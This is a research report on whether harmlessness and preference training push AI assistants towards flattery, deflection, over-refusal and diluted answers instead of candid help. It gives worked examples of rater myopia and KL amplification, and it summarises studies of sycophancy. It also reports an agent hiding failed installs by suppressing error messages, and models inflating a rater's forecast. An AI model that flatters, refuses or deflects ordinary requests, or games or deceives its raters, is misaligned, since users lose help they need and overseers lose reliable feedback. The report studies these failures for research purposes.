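# Does harmlessness training make AI assistants avoid help that hurts at first?

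## What is asked, and how assistants are trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text, which their developers have trained further to answer requests well and avoid doing harm. Much of this further training relies on human judgement. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, or the more harmful one, and the developer then adjusts the model towards the kind of answer rated better or less harmful. Raters who have to decide on the spot may mark down advice that is unpleasant at first but helps later, because it is less comfortable to read or looks risky.

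### Three requests

A founder shows an assistant the plan for a pet-food subscription and asks for feedback. Each new customer costs $90 in advertising and brings in $60 before cancelling, and the founder intends to quit a salaried job next month. A patient with a cancer that treatment can slow but not cure asks how long people in that position usually live. A student with an exam in two weeks pastes in an algebra exercise and a failed attempt at it, and asks for the answer.

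Each request has a useful answer that the person will not enjoy. An assistant can avoid giving it by flattering the person, deflecting, refusing, or softening the answer so much that the person misses the point.

| | Candid answer | Flattering | Deflecting or refusing | Diluting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | The plan loses $30 on every customer, and growth makes the loss bigger; fix that before resigning | Praises the vision and the size of the market | Suggests a financial adviser and assesses nothing | Lists many strengths, then mentions that advertising costs "may be worth monitoring" |
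| Patient | Gives the usual range in months, what shifts it, and which decisions depend on it | Praises the patient's strength and predicts that they will beat the odds | Says only that the oncologist can answer | Says that everyone is different and buries the figure in qualifications |
| Student | Points to the line where the attempt went wrong and asks for another try | Calls the attempt excellent and supplies the solution | Declines to help with homework | Offers a hint with the full solution directly beneath it |

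The student's case differs from the others in that the hard part is effort, not bad news. It also shows that withholding something isn't enough to make an answer candid, because an assistant that declines to help with homework also withholds the solution but doesn't teach the student anything.

Researchers have names for most of these evasions. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or giving way to the user more than the merits warrant. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the word more narrowly, for answers that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That definition suits factual questions, but the founder has asked for an opinion and has stated no belief that anyone could check. To cover such cases, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, widened the idea using the sociologist Erving Goffman's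 concept of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Social sycophancy means protecting that self-image when giving advice, by validating, hedging or accepting the user's framing. One of their examples is a longboarder who asks how to become fearless again after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. A sycophantic answer gives tips for fearlessness, whereas a human adviser replied that the fear was healthy.

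Face has a positive side, the wish for approval, and a negative side, the wish to be free of imposition. Flattery serves the positive side, while dilution more often serves the negative one. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, links the negative side to models that withhold correction even when a user is plainly mistaken. Deflection is a reply that lacks the substance the user asked for, like one that only recommends a professional. It overlaps with what Cheng and colleagues call indirect action, such as advice to breathe deeply or talk to someone when the person needs to leave a toxic relationship.

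### What counts as help with short-term costs

Help that hurts at first is help that is unpleasant or takes effort now, that benefits the person later, and that the person would endorse in hindsight. Each of these three conditions excludes something that people easily confuse with candour.

Rudeness doesn't count as help that hurts at first, because the hurt has to come from the substance. "This loses $30 a customer" hurts no matter who says it, and adding an insult hurts more without helping more. A kind answer to the patient is still candid if it contains the figure. Politeness may even help people act on the substance, since Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to follow advice when the adviser put it politely. But measurements can confuse delivery with substance. The test for social sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, ELEPHANT, counts emotional validation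 as one sign of it. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, reports experiments in which ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opened a correct and independent reply. Cold replies written to score as low as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most of them failed the part of the rival test that asks for a fitting amount of warmth.

The second condition excludes discomfort without benefit. For example, if a founder has already fixed the unit costs and wants a proofread, a lecture on how often start-ups fail is unpleasant and doesn't help them.

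Hindsight endorsement is the hardest condition to apply. Some patients do not want a prognosis and, looking back, would still wish they had not been given one. An engineer who needs an equation solved for a report due at noon has no use for a tutorial. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude, makes a similar distinction. It accepts reliance on the assistant that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for code without wishing to learn to write it, but not if that person has said they want to improve. The same response can therefore be help that hurts at first for one person and an imposition on another, and an assistant often has only a few lines of text to tell which applies. Researchers face a related problem, because a founder who heard only praise and went bankrupt cannot report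 on a warning they never received.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Later researchers treat this method as standard.

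Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the examples, which covered some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each pair carries a preference label, which records which of the two answers the rater judged better.

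With labels for 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Anthropic's researchers call it a preference model. Its scores have a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen by a rater. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The score therefore predicts raters' choices and doesn't separately estimate benefit. If raters tend not to choose the answer that tells the founder about the $30 loss, that answer gets a low score, however much money it would have saved.

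The last step is preference training, which moves the model towards answers that raters or a reward model prefer. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and penalised the model for drifting far from its SFT version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer in each labelled pair. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critical review of these techniques, that DPO depends just as much on human labels.

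Two features of the training method matter for help whose benefits come later. In InstructGPT's training, each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, so no later event can change the score. The second feature is that people other than the raters wrote most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater who has only the prompt to go on may misread what its writer wanted. A rater judging an answer about the founder's plan also has none of their own savings at stake.

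Rater myopia occurs when raters give too little weight to an answer's later effects because they rate it before those effects occur. To study it, researchers distinguish an immediate rating, given when the conversation ends, from a hindsight rating, given once its results are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a training method on that difference. Their raters learn the simulated outcome of a purchase before they judge the advice that led to it.

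### Two kinds of label

The terms "helpful" and "harmless" come from Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should be helpful (make a clear attempt at the task), honest (give accurate information and express the right degree of uncertainty) and harmless (avoid offence, decline to aid dangerous acts, and handle sensitive or consequential advice with modesty and care). They anticipated the problem this report examines, noting in an appendix that one cannot be honest or helpful towards a person without sometimes saying something that, taken by itself, harms them, for example by hurting their feelings.

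If failing to act in someone's best interest already counts as harm, then flattering the founder is harmful, and in principle the two criteria become one and no longer conflict. Askell and colleagues kept them separate in practice because this makes active harm easier to tell from a withheld benefit. But a comforting, evasive answer is a withheld benefit, so a rater labeling responses for active harm has little reason to object to it.

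Harmlessness training is preference training on labels that mark which answer is more or less harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers compare replies for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, the workers asked a model for assistance with tasks, plans and decisions, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which the training then treated as the worse one. The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

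Harmlessness training uses conversations about things like bank robbery, and few of them resemble a founder's or an algebra student's request. If the training affects answers to these users, the effect must spread from the requests it covered to requests it did not. This seems to have happened when early models from this project began recommending therapy at any sign of displeasure. The patient's case is closer to what the training covered, because a frank prognosis can itself look like a harmful reply.

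The two suspected causes are raters who prefer comforting answers and harm labels that favour cautious ones. The first would mainly produce flattery and the second mainly deflection, while dilution could come from either. The two causes overlap, because some caution also entered through the helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues largely left crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise as inviting inconsistent standards. But the longer instructions for the helpfulness job said that the AI should always be polite and friendly, and that on important or sensitive questions it should be humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice. OpenAI's raters at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the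 answer, and replaced it with narrower checks, such as one for violent content. A prognosis poses the same difficulty, since its harm or benefit depends on what the patient does next.

### Written principles and refusals

Some labels now come from models instead of human raters. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model produce the harmlessness labels from a short list of written principles. In the first phase, a model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model chose between two answers according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Under one of these, the model had to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would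 more likely say". The researchers then trained a preference model on these choices in the usual way.

This makes the answer depend less on the taste of raters and partly on the wording of the principles, which a developer can change. That 2022 example includes politeness and friendliness but not long-term benefit. In the far longer 2026 constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues ask the model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests. They also warn that a rule such as always recommending professional help on emotional topics could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person. They concede that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not match the text.

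Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, overlaps with harmlessness training but need not involve comparisons, because developers can add refusals to the examples for SFT. Its characteristic error is over-refusal, or declining an acceptable request. Refusal training was for years the most common approach to safety, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive alternatives, but developers have lately moved towards explanations and safer substitutes. OpenAI made such a change with GPT-5. The method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) replaces a yes-or-no decision about the request with a reward that depends on the answer. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits both direct and indirect help. This should spare the patient a flat refusal, but it may not prevent deflection, because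 redirecting the patient to the oncologist might earn credit as indirect help.

### Three testable questions

The question of whether harmlessness training makes assistants avoid help that hurts at first combines several questions, and evidence on one can mislead readers about the others.

Do labels score help that hurts at first lower than a more comfortable answer to the same prompt? The cleanest test would use pairs of answers that match in accuracy, length and courtesy and differ only in whether they include the unwelcome part. It would count how often raters and reward models choose each one, keeping helpfulness and harmlessness labels separate. Existing datasets offer rougher evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. But users are often right, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), an analysis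 of three preference datasets, reports that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest margins often fell where agreement was appropriate. A count of agreeable answers is therefore weak evidence without a check on whether the agreement was deserved.

Does training on those labels reduce such help? A bias in the labels may be too faint for a model to pick up, and a model may have learned to avoid such help earlier, from internet text or from the example answers used in SFT. Researchers can test this by giving one model the same prompts before and after preference training. Paired training runs that differ only in their labels provide better evidence. One run could include the harmlessness comparisons and the other omit them, or one could use immediate ratings and the other hindsight ratings. Only paired runs like these can separate the two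 suspected causes.

Another question is whether deployed assistants give too little help that hurts at first. Records of real conversations can show how often assistants flatter, deflect or water down their answers, and OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 shows that the problem can reach the public. Deciding how much is too little also requires a standard. Cheng and colleagues compare models with human advisers but do not treat the human answer as the correct one. Later outcomes would be a stronger standard, such as whether the student passes the exam or whether the patient still stands by the decisions they made. Even a clear shortfall would not show that the labels caused it, since a company's instructions to a finished model can also make it more guarded. The labels can also discourage candor without causing a shortfall in the released model, if raters mark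 down the candid answer to the founder and the developer's written principles restore it before release.

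## Why ratings given at once can undervalue later benefit

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so a delayed benefit raises an answer's score only if raters take it into account.

### A worked example

Suppose the founder with the pet-food plan could get either a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer is worth −2 to the founder now, because it is unpleasant to read, and +5 later, because it saves money, for a total of +3. The flattering answer is worth +1 now and −1 later, for a total of 0.

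Rater myopia can be written as a weight, d, on the later effects, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). The rater's score for an answer is then

r = value now + d × value later

which comes to −2 + 5d for the candid answer and 1 − d for the flattering one. The earlier formula for predicting choices from scores, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives

P(candid preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_flattering − r_candid)) = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6d))

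The candid answer wins about 14% of comparisons at d = 0.2, ties with the other answer at d = 0.5, and wins about 95% at d = 1.

A careless rater chooses partly at random, which lowers the candid answer's chance of being chosen from 95% towards 50% but never below it, so with enough labels a reward model still ranks the two answers correctly. A myopic rater with d below 0.5, however, prefers the less useful answer, so more labels only reinforce the wrong ranking.

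### How training widens the gap

Preference training doesn't simply reproduce the raters' win rates. In the standard formulation, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the developer looks for the model with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift between the two models' distributions of answers, and a KL weight, τ, sets how much each unit of drift costs. The best solution has a simple form:

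share after training ∝ share before training × e^(score / τ)

A smaller τ means stronger optimisation, because the model can move further from the starting model to get a high score. The table shows the share of candid answers after training if the starting model gave each answer half the time.

| Weight on later effects (d) | KL weight 1 (same as the raters' win rate) | KL weight 0.5 | KL weight 0.1 |
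|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

At d = 0.4, raters still choose the candid answer about one time in three, but strong optimisation almost eliminates it. At d = 0.6, it almost eliminates flattery instead. Training amplifies the raters' preference, so a small error in their weighting matters most near the point where they would choose the two answers equally often.

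The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the candid answer 90% of the time, then at d = 0.2 that share would fall to 60% with a KL weight of 1 and to 20% with a KL weight of 0.5. In theory, switching to DPO would not avoid this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that DPO's derivation begins from the same solution.

### From biased choices to a sycophantic model

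In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this result. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and measure sycophancy as the probability that the model endorses that belief. They connect raters' choices to the reward model's scores, and those scores to the trained model's behaviour.

Training multiplies each answer's share by a factor of e^(score/τ), so it increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with that factor among the starting model's own answers. When optimisation is weak, this means that sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. The size of the change also depends on how mixed the starting model's answers are. If the model already corrects the user almost every time, training has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues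 prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Average scores can mislead when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose that every flattering answer scores 1, while one in twenty candid answers is put so well that it scores 3 and the rest score 0. If the two kinds start out equally common, the candid share falls to 42% with a KL weight of 1 but rises to 74% with a KL weight of 0.5. Stronger optimisation can therefore make candid answers more common if raters score the best of them highly enough.

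The scores are learned from raters' comparisons, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the scores favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues average, across these pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the scores favour agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the number has to exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's error.

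Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, a reward model can score corrections higher on average. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might each beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so corrections get the higher average score. An audit of preference data that counts only wins could therefore misjudge what a reward model will learn from it.

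These theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training only approximates all three, and the paper acknowledges that this could change the predicted effect.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. When a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with it. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from raising agreement above its starting level. They prove that, of all the models that meet this limit, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. For the founder's two answers at d = 0.2, the penalty would be 1.8 points, the whole gap between the scores, and the candid share would return to 50%. The correction therefore preserves the starting model's candour but does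 not increase it. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it would not apply to the cancer patient's question about life expectancy, which contains no false belief. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

The experiments used factual questions from the test set of Sharma and colleagues, in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models scored the answers. The answers written for accuracy had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. This proportion was similar across reward models of very different sizes.

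The team next used best-of-N sampling with a different model. Drawing more drafts made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

This is good evidence that scores drive behaviour in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence about raters, because the team did not measure their choices. The reward models may also have given higher scores for the encouraging style that came with the instruction to agree, as the paper acknowledges. And anyone can check the answer to a trivia question immediately, but the value of telling the founder about the $30 loss appears only later.

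### Whose discomfort counts

So far the rater has felt the founder's discomfort in full. A stranger might not. Let c be the weight that a rater gives to how the answer feels now, so that

r = c × value now + d × value later

The candid answer now leads by 6d − 3c points, so it wins most comparisons when d is more than half of c. A fully detached rater (c = 0) prefers it at any positive d. When d is 0.2, this rater chooses the candid answer 77% of the time, while a rater who shares the discomfort in full (c = 1) chooses it 14% of the time, and the two answers tie at c = 0.4.

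This suggests that ratings from users themselves, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, should be more biased against candour than ratings from paid strangers. But that follows only if detachment lowers c more than d. A stranger who doesn't feel the founder's disappointment may not care much about the founder's savings either. If both weights fall to a fifth of the user's, to c = 0.2 and d = 0.04, the candid answer wins 41% of comparisons, which is closer to even but still less often than the flattering answer.

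Shapira and colleagues make the same prediction for a different reason. They conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models, because a person with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. Prompts like the patient's could distinguish between the two explanations. The patient has stated no belief for an answer to repeat, so a bias in the patient's own ratings would suggest that discomfort is the cause.

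Anthropic's crowdworkers rated answers to their own requests, while OpenAI's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's. Comparing the two datasets is a poor test of whether this difference affects ratings, because the two groups also had different instructions, and a crowdworker may have made up a business plan just to complete the task. A better test would have the person who asked and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

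The model gives different results when raters label harm instead of choosing the better answer. A third possible answer deflects by only recommending a financial adviser, and is worth 0 both now and later. A user asked which answer is better will rank flattery above deflection at any d below 1. If the question is instead which answer does more harm, and the rater counts only losses, the candid answer has a loss of 2, the flattering answer a loss of d, and the deflecting answer no loss. The rater then judges deflection less harmful than candour 88% of the time, whatever the value of d, because the later benefit of candour is not counted.

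Making raters more far-sighted would therefore not address this second cause. The broader definition of harm that Askell and colleagues set aside in practice would help, because it would count against deflection the 5 points that the candid answer would have saved.

### Forecasts that the answer itself can change

The weight d describes how much a rater cares about later effects, assuming the rater knows what they will be. Someone who rates an answer immediately has to guess. Liang and colleagues call this guess foresight value, the benefit a person expects at the end of a conversation, given the beliefs the conversation has left them with. They contrast it with hindsight value, the benefit expected when the outcomes come from a separate model of the world that has not absorbed the assistant's claims. The conversation still affects hindsight value through what the person decides to do, but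 making the person optimistic does not raise it by itself.

An assistant trained on foresight value can earn a higher rating by changing the rater's forecast, without giving better help. Suppose the flattering answer persuades the rater that it will be worth +4 later, when it will actually be worth −1. Its score rises to 1 + 4d, and even a rater who counts later effects in full (d = 1) now picks the candid answer only 12% of the time. Asking this rater to think harder about the long term would barely help, because they already give later effects full weight but are misinformed about them. Liang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour positive illusion, in which a model invents or exaggerates good points and leaves out or plays down bad ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists manipulation of the rater and exploitation of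 the rater's errors among the disputed risks of the method.

The RLHS training method replaces the rater's guess with a simulated outcome. The simulation can be wrong, but the assistant has no way to profit from the errors if its answer can't influence them. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees N steps of consequences makes choices that approach those of a rater who sees everything. The largest possible error in the difference between two scores is

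γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which the user's own interests discount each further step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.4 after thirty.

The formula limits the worst case but does not guarantee that every extra step improves the ratings. A month after the candid answer, the founder may have done nothing but rework prices, while a founder who heard praise may still be enjoying the launch. A rater shown only that month could become more opposed to candour.

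*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related problem, in which raters see only part of what an AI system did. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about the hidden part and chooses the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the system to produce results that look good.

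In one of their examples, an agent installing software can suppress error messages. If the rater sees a clean log and suspects nothing, the agent gets a good rating and learns to hide failed installations. In another, the rater is too suspicious of silent logs, so the agent produces needlessly long ones.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the system accepts a real loss so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that if RLHF produces behaviour that looks best but isn't, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with truly optimal behaviour that RLHF would have rejected. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and that a given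 event always looks the same to the rater.

Their examples concern events that have already happened out of the rater's sight, but the mathematics also applies to events that haven't happened yet. Praise that makes the founder's plan look sound would count as inflation. A candid answer with three pages of defence against a sceptical rater's objections might be overjustified, and the founder could easily miss its main point.

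The gap between appearance and reality disappears if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. A rater who knew that an assistant praised every plan would learn nothing from its praise. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. They also find that a developer who accounts perfectly for the rater's beliefs may still be unable to determine the right answer. If two outcomes look identical to the rater, the developer can learn only their average value from the labels, however many there are. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, a method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three.

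### Which premises need evidence

The arithmetic holds for any numbers, so the argument depends on whether real raters resemble the ones it describes. Its most important premise is that raters give later effects too little weight. Several recent papers state this confidently. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, argues that labels from single sessions overemphasise immediate comfort. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected during an interaction trains models for immediate approval. Both arguments give reasons to expect myopia, but neither includes a measurement of d.

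In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite research on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to favour immediate rewards disproportionately over delayed ones. That research makes it plausible that the founder would undervalue later benefits when rating advice about their own money. It applies less directly to a paid rater, who neither feels the discomfort nor receives the savings.

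*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that when people compared short stretches of behaviour, their choices reflected both the reward collected along the way and the value of the position each stretch led to. This is evidence that people give later benefit some weight, at least when they can see what the behaviour is leading to.

Ordinary preference data can't show how much ratings given at once undervalue later benefit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual analysis treats disagreement between raters as noise around a stable preference. If the candid answer wins 14% of comparisons, the cause could be a low d, a false forecast, sympathy with the founder's feelings or dislike of a blunt tone, and the label is the same in each case. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change what raters know or are told to do.

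In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments of this kind with a simple game. Participants compared two paths for a vehicle that crossed a grid, collecting coins on the way to a much more valuable goal. A path could earn more points in the stretch shown but leave the vehicle in a worse position at the end of it.

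Participants trained to count only the visible points, or to count the value of the final position as well, made choices closer to the rule they had learned. Displaying the relevant figure beside each path also shifted choices towards the matching rule, even without any instruction to use it. Rewording the question shifted choices less reliably. In a new game, participants trained to count only visible points continued to do so, but training to count the final position's value as well had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect that the harder rule tired people out.

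Instructions can therefore change how raters weigh the future, though the habit may not last when the task changes. The game also made forecasting unusually easy, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the value of every object and how the vehicle moved. Someone rating advice on a pet-food subscription doesn't have that kind of information. An instruction to consider long-term benefit might raise d without correcting a false forecast.

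Horter and colleagues propose correcting the labels afterwards. A language model estimates how likely each rater's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and training gives less weight to the choices that seem biased. In tests on multiple-choice problems with known answers, the method helped even when biased labels outnumbered sound ones by three to one. But the researchers had created those biased labels themselves, so the tests show that a known bias can be reduced, but not how common it is among raters. In the founder's case, the language model would have to identify praise as the worse answer, which requires much the same forecast that the rater got wrong.

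Expert raters would help most with forecasting. An oncologist knows which decisions a prognosis affects, and an experienced investor would see at once that more customers mean bigger losses. Experts can still be biased, and Horter and colleagues note that physicians can cling to an initial diagnosis. An oncologist also can't tell from expertise alone whether a particular patient wants to hear the figure. An expert's judgement can also have little effect on the rating if the instructions favour caution. An oncologist who followed Anthropic's early guidance on sensitive questions might mark down the same prognosis they would have given in person.

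## What human raters and reward models prefer

Researchers can look for a bias against candour in choices that raters have already made. They take pairs of answers from a preference dataset, have a language model judge which answer in each pair is more agreeable or comforting, and check whether raters tended to choose that one. To test a reward model, they can also write new answers and compare the scores it gives them. These audits can show whether raters and reward models prefer comfortable answers, but they can't directly measure whether raters are short-sighted.

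### Agreement with the user's beliefs

Later audits build on one that Sharma and colleagues carried out on the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. For each of 15,000 randomly drawn pairs, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, optimism and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a logistic regression:

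P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data correctly predicted about 72%.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone outranked it in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Each feature had a small effect by itself, with the largest raising an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%. Strong optimisation can amplify a preference of that size. If an agreeing and a correcting answer start out equally common and raters choose the agreeing one 56% of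 the time, training with a KL weight of 0.1 raises its share to about 92%.

None of the 23 features measured whether an answer contained something the user would rather not hear. Agreement with the user is a poor proxy for this, since a founder who writes "I suspect this plan is hopeless" would be comforted by an answer that disagreed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how often a wrong but agreeable answer scores higher than a correct one. They sorted 266 misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer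 scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure partly reflects how well the answers were written. People wrote the corrections without further detail, while the agreeing answers were the ones another preference model scored highest out of 4,096 drafts. The result still suggests that a candid answer to the founder should show the arithmetic behind the $30 loss, because a verdict alone would do worse against fluent praise.

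Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of answers, one that corrected a misconception and explained why, and one that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the corrections could not hurt their pride. The effect of difficulty suggests that they couldn't tell which answer was true, which is more like a misjudgment than a dislike of bad news.

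In a further test, the same preference model picked the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier Claude model. Choosing from more drafts made the selected answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. The preference model did even better when the researchers began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth. This implies that its preference for agreement depended partly on what the user appeared to want.

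The preference model also often chose a sycophantic draft when a truthful one was available. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 drafts for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model chose a sycophantic draft about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which picks a truthful draft whenever one exists, would have chosen a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time.

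### Warmth and hedging in personal advice

Personal advice is closer than trivia to the founder's and the patient's situations. Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for such advice in three datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 in UltraFeedback. They used the judges from ELEPHANT to compare preferred with rejected answers.

The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language. In one example, a user who hates winter asks how to get through it. All the answers offer similar tips, but only the preferred one first acknowledges the user's feelings. The preferred answers did not differ significantly from the others in how often they accepted the user's framing or suggested only coping measures that would leave the user's situation unchanged.

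Validation and indirect language concern wording, while the other two measures concern what the advice says. Raters in these datasets therefore seem to have liked gentle wording without clearly preferring gentler advice. A kind answer that tells the founder about the loss could still score well. The preference for indirect language is a worse sign for candour than the preference for validation, because enough hedging can hide the loss altogether.

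The measurements are rough. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version of the same work, reports that the judges for validation, indirectness and framing matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. But *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes cases where the validation judge counted sympathy for somebody else in the story as sympathy for the user. *FIGS* varied the delivery of correct replies and found that the framing judge flagged many of those too.

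The conference version again concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes the differences it found across four datasets as small. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores models at successive stages of training to investigate whether a small difference in labels affects the trained model.

### When agreement is deserved

Since users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates deserved from undeserved agreement in three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions) and Community Alignment (where annotators in five countries choose among four answers). A language model first classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.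 In a check on 299 examples, it matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
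| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
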